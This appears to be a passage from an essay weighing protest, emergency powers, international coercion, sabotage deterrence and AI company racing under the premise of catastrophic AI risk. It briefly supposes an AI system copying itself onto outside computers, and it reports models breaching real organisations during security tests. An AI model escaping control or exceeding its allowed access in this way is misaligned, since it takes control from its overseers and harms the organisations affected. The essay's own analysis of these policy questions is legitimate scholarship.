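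The verdict doesn't settle whether the blockade was morally wrong. Kaufmyn acted openly, hurt nobody and said she was willing to accept the consequences, so she met most of Rawls's conditions. The blockade was not a last resort, but the catastrophic-risk premise relaxes that condition. The wrong was also small, and a threshold deontologist who sets a low threshold for minor offences could permit it even if it reduced the risk only very slightly. Given the premise, the blockade was probably permissible if it did more good than harm, but it is far from certain that it did. Only about 20 supporters and one news outlet came to a press conference at the start of the trial, though her jailing later attracted attention abroad.

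### Campaigners who stay within the law

Many campaigners who share Stop AI's fears reject its methods. Reichstadter and Kirchner met through PauseAI and, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), bonded over civil resistance and direct action, neither of which PauseAI allows. Techdirt reports that Stop AI calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance group".

A group can have good reasons to obey the law even if it thinks breaking it would sometimes be justified. PauseAI needs legislators to meet its members and concerned parents to join its marches. A rule against all lawbreaking is also easier to enforce than a rule against violence alone, because an organiser doesn't have to judge whether a member's plan goes too far. But lawful protests are easy to ignore. Reichstadter credited the blockades with attracting attention around the world.

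Stop AI's language also creates a problem for its commitment to nonviolence. Before the planned trial, Kirchner said that the group had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI, and that letting the company continue would be like allowing the murder of everyone he loved. Somebody who takes that comparison literally may conclude that peaceful protest isn't enough, since sitting in front of a locked door would be a weak response to murder. Nonviolence makes sense if the purpose of a blockade is to persuade the public, because violence would make persuasion harder.

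Stop AI has continued to break the law since Kaufmyn's conviction. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated lawfully outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Later that day, Stop AI members blocked the entrance and police arrested about four people, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

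### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike on a public sidewalk breaks no law. On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to developing the technology. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reports that Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, soon started another outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked DeepMind to stop development if other companies did the same. He ended his strike after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Reichstadter lasted 30 days and got no response from Amodei.

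In late November 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same Anthropic building. He asked the company to give up recursive self-improvement, spend its money on lobbying for an AI treaty between two countries, and warn its users about its product. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Tom's Hardware) quotes him saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for more than 40 days. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was still there on 2 December, his tenth day.

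Callender's remark shows why some people regard hunger strikes as coercive. The striker creates a new harm, his own death, and arranges for his opponent to take the blame. The best-known complaint of this kind is about the fast to the death that Mohandas Gandhi began in 1932 against a plan to let the Dalits, the lowest group in India's caste system, elect their own representatives separately. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, gave in and later condemned the fast as coercion. He had good grounds, because Gandhi had millions of followers and his death could have led to attacks on Dalits.

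A few hunger strikers have little power over Anthropic, which can refuse their demands, as it did in 2025, and lose little except some goodwill. Their strikes work mainly by showing that they are sincere enough to suffer for their cause. Most of the harm falls on the strikers themselves, so a hunger strike is easier to defend than a blockade, which also imposes on other people. The greater worry is that a frightened young person will die or be permanently injured while achieving very little. Movement leaders who praise a hunger strike share some responsibility if others copy it.

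### Who gets to say that democracy has failed?

Reichstadter ended his 2025 strike with a post accusing "corrupt and inept governments" of protecting the AI companies. Many protesters similarly argue that people may disrupt a company's business once democratic means have failed to restrain it.

A political system can work properly and still produce the wrong answer. If most voters wanted a halt and lobbyists stopped Congress from voting on it, protesters could fairly say the system had failed. But a group demanding a permanent ban is asking for more than most Americans want, so it can't claim to speak for a majority the government has ignored. Campaigners who want a slowdown have a better case. People outside the United States have a different and stronger complaint, because American companies expose them to the risk and they can't vote in American elections.

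In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026), Markus Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University in Sweden, defends disruption without relying on the claim that other channels have failed. He thinks Kaufmyn's case is about citizens' responsibilities as well as their rights. He draws on the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, who argues that disruption makes people confront injustices they would rather not know about. Holdo thinks AI makes this more urgent because its makers design it to reorganise daily life in ways that are hard to question. On this view, even a healthy democracy needs some disruption, because its citizens would otherwise stop thinking about what they have come to accept.

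Holdo argues convincingly for the value of protest, but less convincingly for a responsibility to break the law. He says scholars of democracy have never seriously disputed that protests are indispensable. But most protests are legal, and someone can value protest and still think Kaufmyn should have moved to the sidewalk. Holdo also says Thomas Hobbes believed that subjects must always be free to withdraw their consent to the state, but Hobbes denied that they could depose a ruler who still protected them. Hobbes did think people keep the right to defend their own lives, which would have been a better starting point for a protester who fears extinction.

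Holdo also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who called the trial farcical because Kaufmyn went to jail while AI executives who admit that their products might cause extinction did not. This is a reasonable complaint about how little the law restrains the companies, but it doesn't show that a court should have ignored the trespass.

The main objection to a right to disrupt is that opponents could claim it too. If sincere fear of mass death justifies disruption, people who think delaying AI kills patients are also justified in chaining the doors of PauseAI or of an AI regulator. Americans who blockaded abortion clinics also believed they were preventing mass killing and that the political system had failed, and courts generally refused to let them plead necessity.

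People who disagree about AI need rules that both sides can follow in the meantime. Stop AI could reply that its belief about the danger is true and its opponents' beliefs are false, but even if that is right, each side will say the same about itself. A better reply is to accept that opponents have the same right, and to claim only as much as one would tolerate from them. Most people could tolerate opponents who locked an empty office on a Saturday and waited for the police, but few would accept a blocked hospital, and nobody should have to accept a firebomb. Rawls's worry about numbers remains, because a thousand groups that each locked one door could make ordinary business impossible. Penalties help limit this, since few people will spend a week in jail for a cause they only half believe in.

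## Does an emergency make state coercion legitimate?

Governments, unlike protesters, can close a data centre, seize its chips and jail anyone who reopens it. A government that does this under ordinary laws has a good claim to legitimacy. That claim is harder to defend if officials say the danger leaves no time to follow ordinary laws or to get the consent of the people they will coerce.

### Safety before democracy

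Political theorists have debated this question in relation to climate change. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, divides legitimacy into two levels. A government has foundational legitimacy if it protects its citizens' lives and seems able to keep doing so, which includes preventing avoidable catastrophes. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways that citizens can accept. Most people in democracies now think this requires elections and basic rights, but the standard has changed over time. In the seventeenth century, for example, Robert Filmer thought rulers had to trace their descent from Adam.

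The standard also relaxes in emergencies. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court, during the American Civil War. Democracies postponed elections and banned meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic, often without anyone questioning their basic right to govern. By contrast, every government in every period must protect lives. Mittiga adds that people must be alive to live well, so democracy and rights depend on safety. He concludes that safety should come first when the two levels conflict. If elections or free speech stopped a government from averting a catastrophe, it could legitimately suspend them, and legitimacy might even require it to.

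Mittiga means this as a warning to act before things get that bad. He argues that emergency measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the crisis requires. Within those limits, he thinks states might be justified in censoring climate disinformation, barring people with ties to polluting industries from office, or overturning a referendum against a carbon tax. He thinks very bad climate policy is enough to make any government illegitimate, but he denies that a fully authoritarian government can become legitimate through good climate policy alone.

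By the same argument, a government that lets companies build AI that may kill its citizens is failing at its most basic task. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in international law. It argues that the right to life and the precautionary principle require states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible. But a duty to protect people doesn't permit a state to use any means to do it, just as police have a duty to prevent murder but usually still need a warrant to search a house.

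### "There is time to make laws"

The main published reply, *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (Lazar and Wallace 2025), distinguishes a crisis from an emergency. (This is Nomi Lazar, the political scientist, not the philosopher Seth Lazar.) The paper compares a crisis to a declaration of love and an emergency to a marriage contract. Anyone can call a situation a crisis, but an emergency is a legal status that the proper authority declares, and it changes what the state may do.

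Lazar and Wallace argue that a state may use emergency powers only when a danger is urgent, sudden and temporary, so that ordinary legislation is impossible or inappropriate. Climate change is urgent but not sudden, and "there is time to make laws." They say that people who want emergency rule anyway believe that democracies will not act, rather than that they cannot, and they call this a refusal of democracy. They also point out that one country's emergency rule can't be necessary for stopping climate change if the other large polluters carry on as before.

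In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) replies that he has always accepted the requirement of necessity and does not support authoritarian government. He rejects the requirement that an emergency be sudden and temporary. He imagines that scientists find an asteroid that is highly likely to hit the Earth by the end of the century, and that only decades of joint effort, beginning now, can prevent a catastrophe. He thinks this would plainly be an emergency, even though the danger would not be sudden and the measures would not be brief.

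The example shows that a slow danger can justify drastic action, but not that it justifies skipping the legislature. A parliament with eighty years' warning of an asteroid has time to vote. If it votes to do nothing, it is a democracy that could act and won't, which is the problem Lazar and Wallace describe. Mittiga's better reply is that wealthy industries have captured many legislatures, so those legislatures' inaction doesn't express what the public wants. ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* similarly blames too little democracy for the West's failure to act. Mittiga's remedy is disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies with legal power over climate policy, ideally with members chosen by lot. In *A Reply to Our Critics*, Lazar and Wallace say they don't endorse existing institutions either, so the two sides are closer than their first exchange suggests.

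Lazar and Wallace also disagree with Mittiga about whether democracies handle climate change better than dictatorships. They say democracies do, partly because officials in a dictatorship hide bad news. In China, for example, some officials have switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose. Mittiga thinks the evidence does not favour either kind of government. If he is right, his own condition of necessity is hard to meet, because nobody can show that suspending democracy would help.

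Another objection is to the ranking itself. Brinkmann (2025), in *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, a review of Mittiga's later book, notes that every society lives with some crime and disorder, and that how much is tolerable depends on what citizens accept. How much AI risk is tolerable depends on this too. Suppose a government could lower the yearly risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.99 percent by cancelling elections for ten years. A rule that always put safety first would require the government to cancel them. If safety comes first only when the risk is intolerable, somebody has to decide what is intolerable, and that decision belongs to the level of legitimacy that Mittiga wanted to set aside.

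### Why AI needs less emergency power than climate change

Mittiga's argument is strongest where protecting people means restricting nearly everybody. Cutting carbon emissions affects how billions of people eat, travel and heat their homes, so majorities may vote against it. A ban on building superintelligence, by contrast, would directly restrict a few companies and their suppliers. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* rejects the claim that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny, because almost nobody was planning to spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre. Yudkowsky adds that some people in the 1940s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons.

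Much of what campaigners want does not require an emergency to justify it. Governments already license nuclear power stations and new medicines under ordinary law, and they could license large AI systems in the same way.

Emergency powers would matter more if the danger came suddenly. Suppose a company discovers that an AI system has copied itself onto outside computers and is spreading. No legislature could pass a law in time, and officials would have good reason to order data centres to shut down immediately. This case meets Lazar and Wallace's conditions better than climate change does. They say that in an emergency, democracies act first and then deliberate to ratify and review what officials did, so the legislature would soon vote on the shutdown order and a court would review it.

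In 2019 the Chilean government sent militarised police against students protesting a rise in metro fares, then declared martial law because of the unrest. Mittiga denies that this was legitimate, because the government was itself the source of the danger and still had peaceful ways to end it. A government that raced to build superintelligence for its own armed forces, then claimed emergency powers because of the risk from superintelligence, would be in much the same position.

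### Lawful force and the forbidden data centre

Yudkowsky defends state force because it is predictable, not because there is an emergency. He accepts the libertarian point that every law ultimately depends on violence, since someone who refuses to pay taxes, refuses the fine and tries to escape from jail may get shot. But a taxpayer can learn the rules, pay and be safe, because lawful force comes from a short list of sources, such as a city, a state and a country. People couldn't learn what to avoid if anyone might use violence for their own reasons.

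The distinction explains why he wants governments to announce in advance that they would destroy a forbidden data centre. If every government understands and believes the threat, nobody should have to carry it out. He thinks vague diplomatic language has helped to start wars, and cites one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's polite warnings as weakness.

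Predictability has moral value even when a law is bad, because people who can avoid violence can plan their lives, but it does not make the law just. Yudkowsky gives the example of a peasant who has to hand over two-thirds of the harvest. An AI treaty could be unfair in the same way. Suppose it let the United States and China keep the world's supervised data centres on their own territory and charge everyone else for access. Other countries could predict the rule and avoid every airstrike, but they would still have a serious complaint.

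It also matters who can avoid the force. A ruler can choose not to build a forbidden data centre, but the technicians who work there may have no choice, and the people living next door have none. A treaty that required a public warning and time to evacuate would let them avoid the force too. The treaty would also need to define a forbidden data centre clearly, perhaps by its total computing power. If engineers later learned to build dangerous systems with fewer chips, the treaty powers would have to lower the limit, and a data centre that was legal when it was built could become a target.

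States outside the treaty are the hardest case. Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He would have the United States and China tell its government that they are terrified, and strike the data centre if diplomacy failed. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate, since a nuclear war would end badly for it.

If he is wrong, many of the victims would probably be South Korean or Japanese. Suppose there were a 2 percent chance of retaliation that killed ten million people. The expected loss would be 200,000 lives, which a consequentialist would accept if the strike lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. But the American and Chinese governments would make that choice for people in Seoul, who would have good reason to demand a say.

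International law does not give the treaty powers the authority they would need to coerce states outside the treaty. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United Nations Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. The Council could approve a strike on North Korea, but it would never approve one on the United States, China or its other three permanent members, because each of them can veto any resolution. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, saying that Iraq would have used it to make bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the bombing drove Iraq to start a secret weapons programme.

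The moral case for coercing a state that never signed the treaty is stronger than the legal one. The state can object that nobody asked for its consent, but if its data centre might kill everyone on Earth, it is imposing that risk on others without their consent, and sovereignty has never included a right to kill foreigners. Refusing to sign therefore can't make a state immune from coercion. It does give the state a claim to see the evidence, to have someone other than its rivals examine it, and to join the treaty on fair terms.

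### When states are unpredictable

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but argued that states don't always provide it, because governments make exceptions to their own rules, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge. The commenter considered Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War legitimate because Parliament, whatever its official standing, kept to norms that the Crown was violating.

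This is a good objection to treating "lawful" as another word for "governmental". If a president ordered a strike on a data centre because its owner had supported his opponent, the strike would be no more predictable than a firebomb. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by saying that he is describing an ideal state and that many countries fall short of it.

The objection does little to justify a private attacker, though. Parliament was a representative body that had made laws for centuries and could appeal to rights that the king had recognised. Someone who firebombs a house has no comparable laws or rights to appeal to. The example does support judging a treaty organisation by its conduct. If it struck some violators but ignored those allied with the great powers, it would lose most of its claim to be using lawful force.

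### Watching everyone

If anyone could build a superintelligence at home, supervising large data centres would no longer be enough. Bostrom discusses this kind of danger in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or mixed in their effects, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, people can make nuclear bombs from everyday materials. Cities would not survive even if only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb.

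He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Extremely effective policing would address the danger from individuals, and effective global governance would address the danger from states, such as an arms race that no country can safely leave.

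Bostrom illustrates what the policing might involve with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings and alerts human officers, who can intervene within minutes. He does not advocate building this system now. He warns that it could make permanent tyranny easier, and suggests designing it so that several independent parties would have to agree before anyone could use it.

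He pays less attention to who could authorise such a system. No existing body could consent on behalf of the whole world. Ending the system would be harder still, because people would have to organise against it while its officers watched them. A safeguard that relies on independent parties fails if one government comes to control them all, and the loss of freedom could then be as permanent as extinction.

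How much coercion AI would require depends partly on engineering. As long as dangerous systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips, inspectors need to watch only factories and data centres. If better methods let someone build such a system on a laptop, a ban would need far more intrusive policing. A person who hates surveillance therefore has a reason to support chip controls early, provided they also slow the research that would make specialised chips unnecessary.

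### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose an arrangement with no world authority. They expect that if one state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would feel threatened whether it succeeded or lost control of the system. The rivals could sabotage the project, covertly at first and with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. If every great power knows this, none should make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and think something like it already exists.

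Deterrence by sabotage requires no signed agreement, which is its main practical advantage over a treaty but also its main weakness as a source of legitimacy. Each government judges for itself whether a rival has gone too far and authorises its own sabotage, usually in secret, so voters may never learn what their government did. A research project that would trigger sabotage is also harder to recognise as a threat than an attack that would trigger nuclear retaliation, because the same data centre might serve a hospital network or a bid for world power.

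States that can each act alone therefore face the same problem as people who can. Suppose five powers each have an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. The chance that at least one of them attacks it is about 41 percent. A treaty requiring three of the five to agree would lower the chance to less than 1 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their thresholds clear and allow inspections, which would reduce the errors. As states do more of this, their arrangement comes closer to a treaty.

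No government can end the arrangement by itself, because it can give up only its own threats. Treaties, by contrast, can be too easy to leave. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets a state leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty with the same clause would offer little protection, but one that nobody could leave would bind generations that never agreed to it. One possible compromise is a fixed term, which the nuclear treaty had at first. It originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it.

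Self-defence offers the best moral argument for sabotage. A country doesn't need a United Nations vote to stop a rival's AI from killing its citizens. But the argument applies only to projects that threaten people's lives. A government losing the race would also want to sabotage a safe project, and could give the same public reason.

### Declaring an existential threat

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes a process called securitisation. A political leader says that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as a nation. If the audience accepts this, the leader can use measures that ordinary politics would not allow. This can happen whether or not the threat is real. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics.

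The theory explains why the words people use about AI have political effects. The prediction "AI may cause human extinction" can also serve as a request for power. Officials might respond by classifying safety research, exempting favoured companies from the law in the name of national defence, or treating critics as security risks. Campaigners who use the warning to seek more public control over AI companies could therefore weaken that control.

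Rita Floyd argues in *The Morality of Security* (2019) that securitisation is sometimes just, and she adapts tests from the ethics of war to judge when. Securitisation can begin justly only if the threat is real and existential, and if the thing under threat deserves protection because it meets basic human needs. The people invoking the threat must sincerely intend to protect it. They must also expect securitisation to do more good than harm and to have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives. The exceptional measures must address only that threat, do as little harm as possible, respect certain human rights, and end when the threat is over.

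If we assume catastrophic risk, we more or less accept that the threat is real, and humanity deserves protection if anything does. But to be legitimate, a government's response must also be sincere and address only the threat, and the assumption establishes neither. A government would be insincere if it banned private superintelligence because of the risk of extinction while its army kept building it. Using the ban to read journalists' messages would go beyond addressing the threat.

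Unlike the traditional ethics of war, Floyd's conditions for starting securitisation do not include a separate test of authority. A sincere and well-informed actor could meet them without having any right to act for the people it was protecting. For AI, this leaves Seth Lazar's question of who holds the power unanswered. The condition that the measures end is also hard to apply, because the knowledge of how to build superintelligence will not disappear. Regular votes on whether to continue them would be a better safeguard than waiting for the danger to pass.

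### What governments do with emergency powers

Past emergencies suggest that the worry about abuse is realistic. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, gives the figure as 75 percent.

These are relative figures, so their importance depends on how often democracies erode anyway. If the chance were normally 4 percent a year (an invented number), an increase of 59 percent would raise it to about 6.4 percent, and one of 75 percent would raise it to 7 percent. Over ten years, the chance of erosion would rise from about 34 percent to about 48 or 52 percent. Duration matters a great deal because restrictions on AI might have to last for decades.

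The association does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and can also make it worse. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has more reason to declare an emergency, and a country in trouble has more emergencies to declare. According to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, the 59 percent estimate adjusts for economic development and inequality, but adjustments like these can't account for a leader's intentions. Whether emergencies cause the decline matters less than it seems for someone deciding whether to trust a government with emergency powers, because the public can't see those intentions either.

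Individual cases show how emergency powers can serve other purposes. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 to revoke the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. Germany's Weimar leaders repeatedly governed by emergency decree when parliament failed to act. Lazar and Wallace argue that this made authoritarian methods seem normal and smoothed the way for Hitler, whose government suspended civil liberties the day after the Reichstag fire in February 1933.

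Legal limits on emergency declarations offer only partial protection. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examines 853 declarations and identifies 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones. Surprisingly, declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where the law required a second legislative chamber to approve them, perhaps because there was one more rule to break. Most of the declarations were lawful, so a country can't rely on its courts to stop every harmful declaration.

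These findings support keeping emergency orders short and putting any lasting restriction into ordinary law. They do not show that democracies should give up emergency powers altogether. A government that could not immediately order a shutdown when an AI system escaped would also be dangerous.

### What citizens can accept

Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argue in "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (2023) that a democracy can do a lot about catastrophic risk without asking its citizens for unusual sacrifices. They propose using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts how much people alive today would pay to be safer. They estimate that the United States could lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion.

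Even a small reduction in catastrophic risk could be worth more than it costs. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. If a catastrophe would kill about 340 million people, lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves 340,000 lives in expectation, which is worth $3.4 trillion even without counting future generations.

Thornley and Shulman contrast this with a policy based on longtermism. If governments gave future people full weight, they would have to keep spending on ever smaller reductions in risk, at great cost to the present generation. Thornley and Shulman think citizens would reject such a policy, so a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. They also think it would be wrong for a government to impose such burdens on its citizens for the sake of future people. If catastrophic risk from AI is assumed, these objections hardly limit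 AI policy, because people now alive have enough reason to want protection. The objections still count against using 10^50 future lives to justify measures that voters oppose.

Citizens can only accept a policy on a risk if someone has described the risk to them, so it matters who describes it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in "Democratising Risk" (2021) that a small and unrepresentative group of scholars has dominated the study of existential risk, and that the field's definitions contain moral views most people do not share. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, for example, includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. On that definition, a permanent ban on superintelligence might itself be a catastrophe, because it could prevent humanity from fulfilling that potential. Someone who accepts the definition could therefore oppose the ban, while someone who cares mainly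 about whether their children will survive could readily support it, even if the two agreed about every fact.

Cremer and Kemp want more public deliberation and a wider range of people in the field. This would not always make risk estimates more accurate, because the public can be wrong about how AI works. But a question such as how much progress to give up for more safety has no technical answer, and experts have no special right to settle it. Citizens' assemblies of the kind Mittiga favours would suit it well.

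In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The second condition gives the public a formal role, so proof of safety would not be enough to lift the ban. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would transform everyone's work and politics, and people could reasonably refuse it.

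The statement requires public support for lifting the ban but not for imposing it. Supporters can defend this difference on the grounds that building superintelligence exposes people to a new danger, while a ban leaves them as they were. That is mostly right, but someone with a disease that AI might have cured also loses by waiting. The statement does not specify how to measure public support or whose support counts, and a majority of Americans would not be a majority of the people at risk.

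### Would certainty replace consent?

A government does not need prior consent for a direct act of rescue when catastrophe is certain. If it knew that a company was about to switch on a system that would kill everyone, it would not need anyone's permission to stop the company. Even a democratic decision to go ahead would carry no authority, because a majority has no right to vote for the death of the minority, let alone of people in other countries.

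An emergency removes the need for consent only for the act that averts it. A firefighter may break down a door without asking, but doesn't get to decide who lives in the house afterwards. Many different treaties could prevent superintelligence, and they would differ on who may keep chips, which medical research may continue and who pays the inspectors, so choosing among them still requires consent.

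In practice, the public has only officials' word that they are certain. In 2003 the American and British governments said confidently that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion. A rule that let officials act without consent whenever they were certain would also apply to mistaken and dishonest officials. If the evidence were strong enough to convince nearly everybody, consent would be easy to get, because few people would vote against measures they believed were needed to keep them alive. The difficult cases are those where the evidence has convinced the government but not the public, which then has good reason to want a say.

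When there is no time to get a legislature's approval first, officials can act and submit their evidence within days. The order then lapses unless the legislature approves it. This works for a shutdown, because the legislature can reopen a data centre that officials closed by mistake. Later review cannot undo deaths from an airstrike, so governments that may one day want to launch one need to agree on the rules, and on who will judge the evidence, well before they have a target.

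## May AI companies take risks for everyone in order to prevent something worse?

If we assume that AI poses a catastrophic risk, the ordinary work of AI companies may endanger everyone. Unlike a government that orders a strike on a data centre, these companies cannot even claim to act for citizens. Some of them admit the danger and defend their work as the best available protection against it.

### The argument for building first

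Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a well-known version of this defence in a January 2026 document on how it wants those models to behave. According to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026), the company wrote that AI might be among the most "potentially dangerous technologies in human history" and admitted that it was building the technology. It argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, so safety-focused developers should stay at the frontier instead of leaving it to less cautious rivals.

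Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also worries about foreign governments and slow legislatures. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports his view that democracies must outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares AI's encounter with slow-moving politics to hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

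The argument works only if several guesses about cause and effect are right. If Anthropic stops, somebody else has to be ready to build dangerous AI about as soon. Anthropic also has to be safer than whoever would otherwise lead, and stay ahead long enough for that to matter. The argument's defenders also count on a leading company's ability to press for good laws, adopt practices that rivals copy, and run safety experiments that need the most advanced models.

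In a rough model, let *R* be the risk of catastrophe if a rival builds the first superintelligence, and *S* the risk if the careful company does. Let *w* be the probability that the careful company gets there first, and *a* the extra risk it creates by speeding up the race. Leaving influence aside, joining the race lowers the overall risk only if *w*(*R* − *S*) is greater than *a*. Nobody knows the real values, but suppose for illustration that *R* is 30 percent, *S* is 20 percent, and the careful company has a one in four chance of winning. Its entry then lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points before counting the effect of a faster race. If the faster race adds three points, joining raises the overall risk.

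The model does not include permission. A company that defends itself this way, like a saboteur, wants people to judge a dangerous act by its expected results.

### Is a careful builder safer than no builder?

The industry's history raises a problem for the argument. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind. Distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and later xAI. Each new company gave the others another competitor. At most one of the four can be the safest, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that the people who enter such a race tend to be those who most overrate their own carefulness.

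*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical forum post, argues that the company's founders significantly sped up AI from the beginning and gave flawed safety reasons for it. If that is right, *a* is large.

The claims about influence and replaceability are also hard to reconcile. In an online debate about Anthropic, a defender said that other companies would carry on if it stopped. An opponent replied that a company giving up a multibillion-dollar business for fear of causing extinction would shock the public and frighten employees at the other companies. Both were guessing, but it is hard to maintain that a company has great influence while it stays in the race and would have none by leaving.

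The model above also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. If five companies instead each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 22.6 percent. A sixth company with only a 2 percent chance raises it to about 24.2 percent, even though it is the safest. To offset the risk it adds, it would have to persuade each of the other five to cut its risk to about 4.6 percent. That isn't an absurd goal, but it means that the sixth company's own good conduct isn't enough to justify it, and the case for it depends on how it changes the others.

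Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed evidence of a safety lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company in a close race has an obvious reason for such a rule, but the rule brings *S* closer to *R* just when the race is tightest. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

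### Risks that nobody agreed to

Häggström objects to the gamble itself. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to lift and asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this to Sam Altman's decision about releasing GPT-5, which Altman had yet to make when Häggström wrote in August 2025. The stakes were far higher, nobody could state the odds, and Altman, unlike the driver, had asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. The fact that everyone survived GPT-5 doesn't answer the objection, because a driver who clears the gap has still gambled with his passengers' lives.

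But nobody can get permission for every risk. Drivers and cooks impose small risks on strangers every day, and Häggström himself wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with one chance in 10^30 of killing him. Everyday risks are fairly easy to justify because they are small, nearly everyone both imposes them and benefits from them, and public rules limit them. A much larger risk can be permissible in a rescue. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, because the operation improves the patient's own chances and the patient cannot be asked.

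Frontier AI doesn't count as an everyday risk on its makers' own estimates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continuing to develop AI. He sets his own at 2 percent, arguing that AI might save us from other dangers that threaten humanity anyway. Amodei has put the risk at between 10 and 25 percent. Häggström adds that if the 2 percent limit applied to each new model separately, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases at that limit.

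In medicine, informed consent includes a right to refuse. If everyone had that right over large engineering projects, one objector could stop any of them, so Häggström asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks consent shouldn't be called informed consent if individuals can't opt out. Hardly any election meets Häggström's standard, but a legislature that debated whether to license these systems, and on what terms, would come much closer to it than a company deciding for itself when to release them.

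### What the companies can say for themselves

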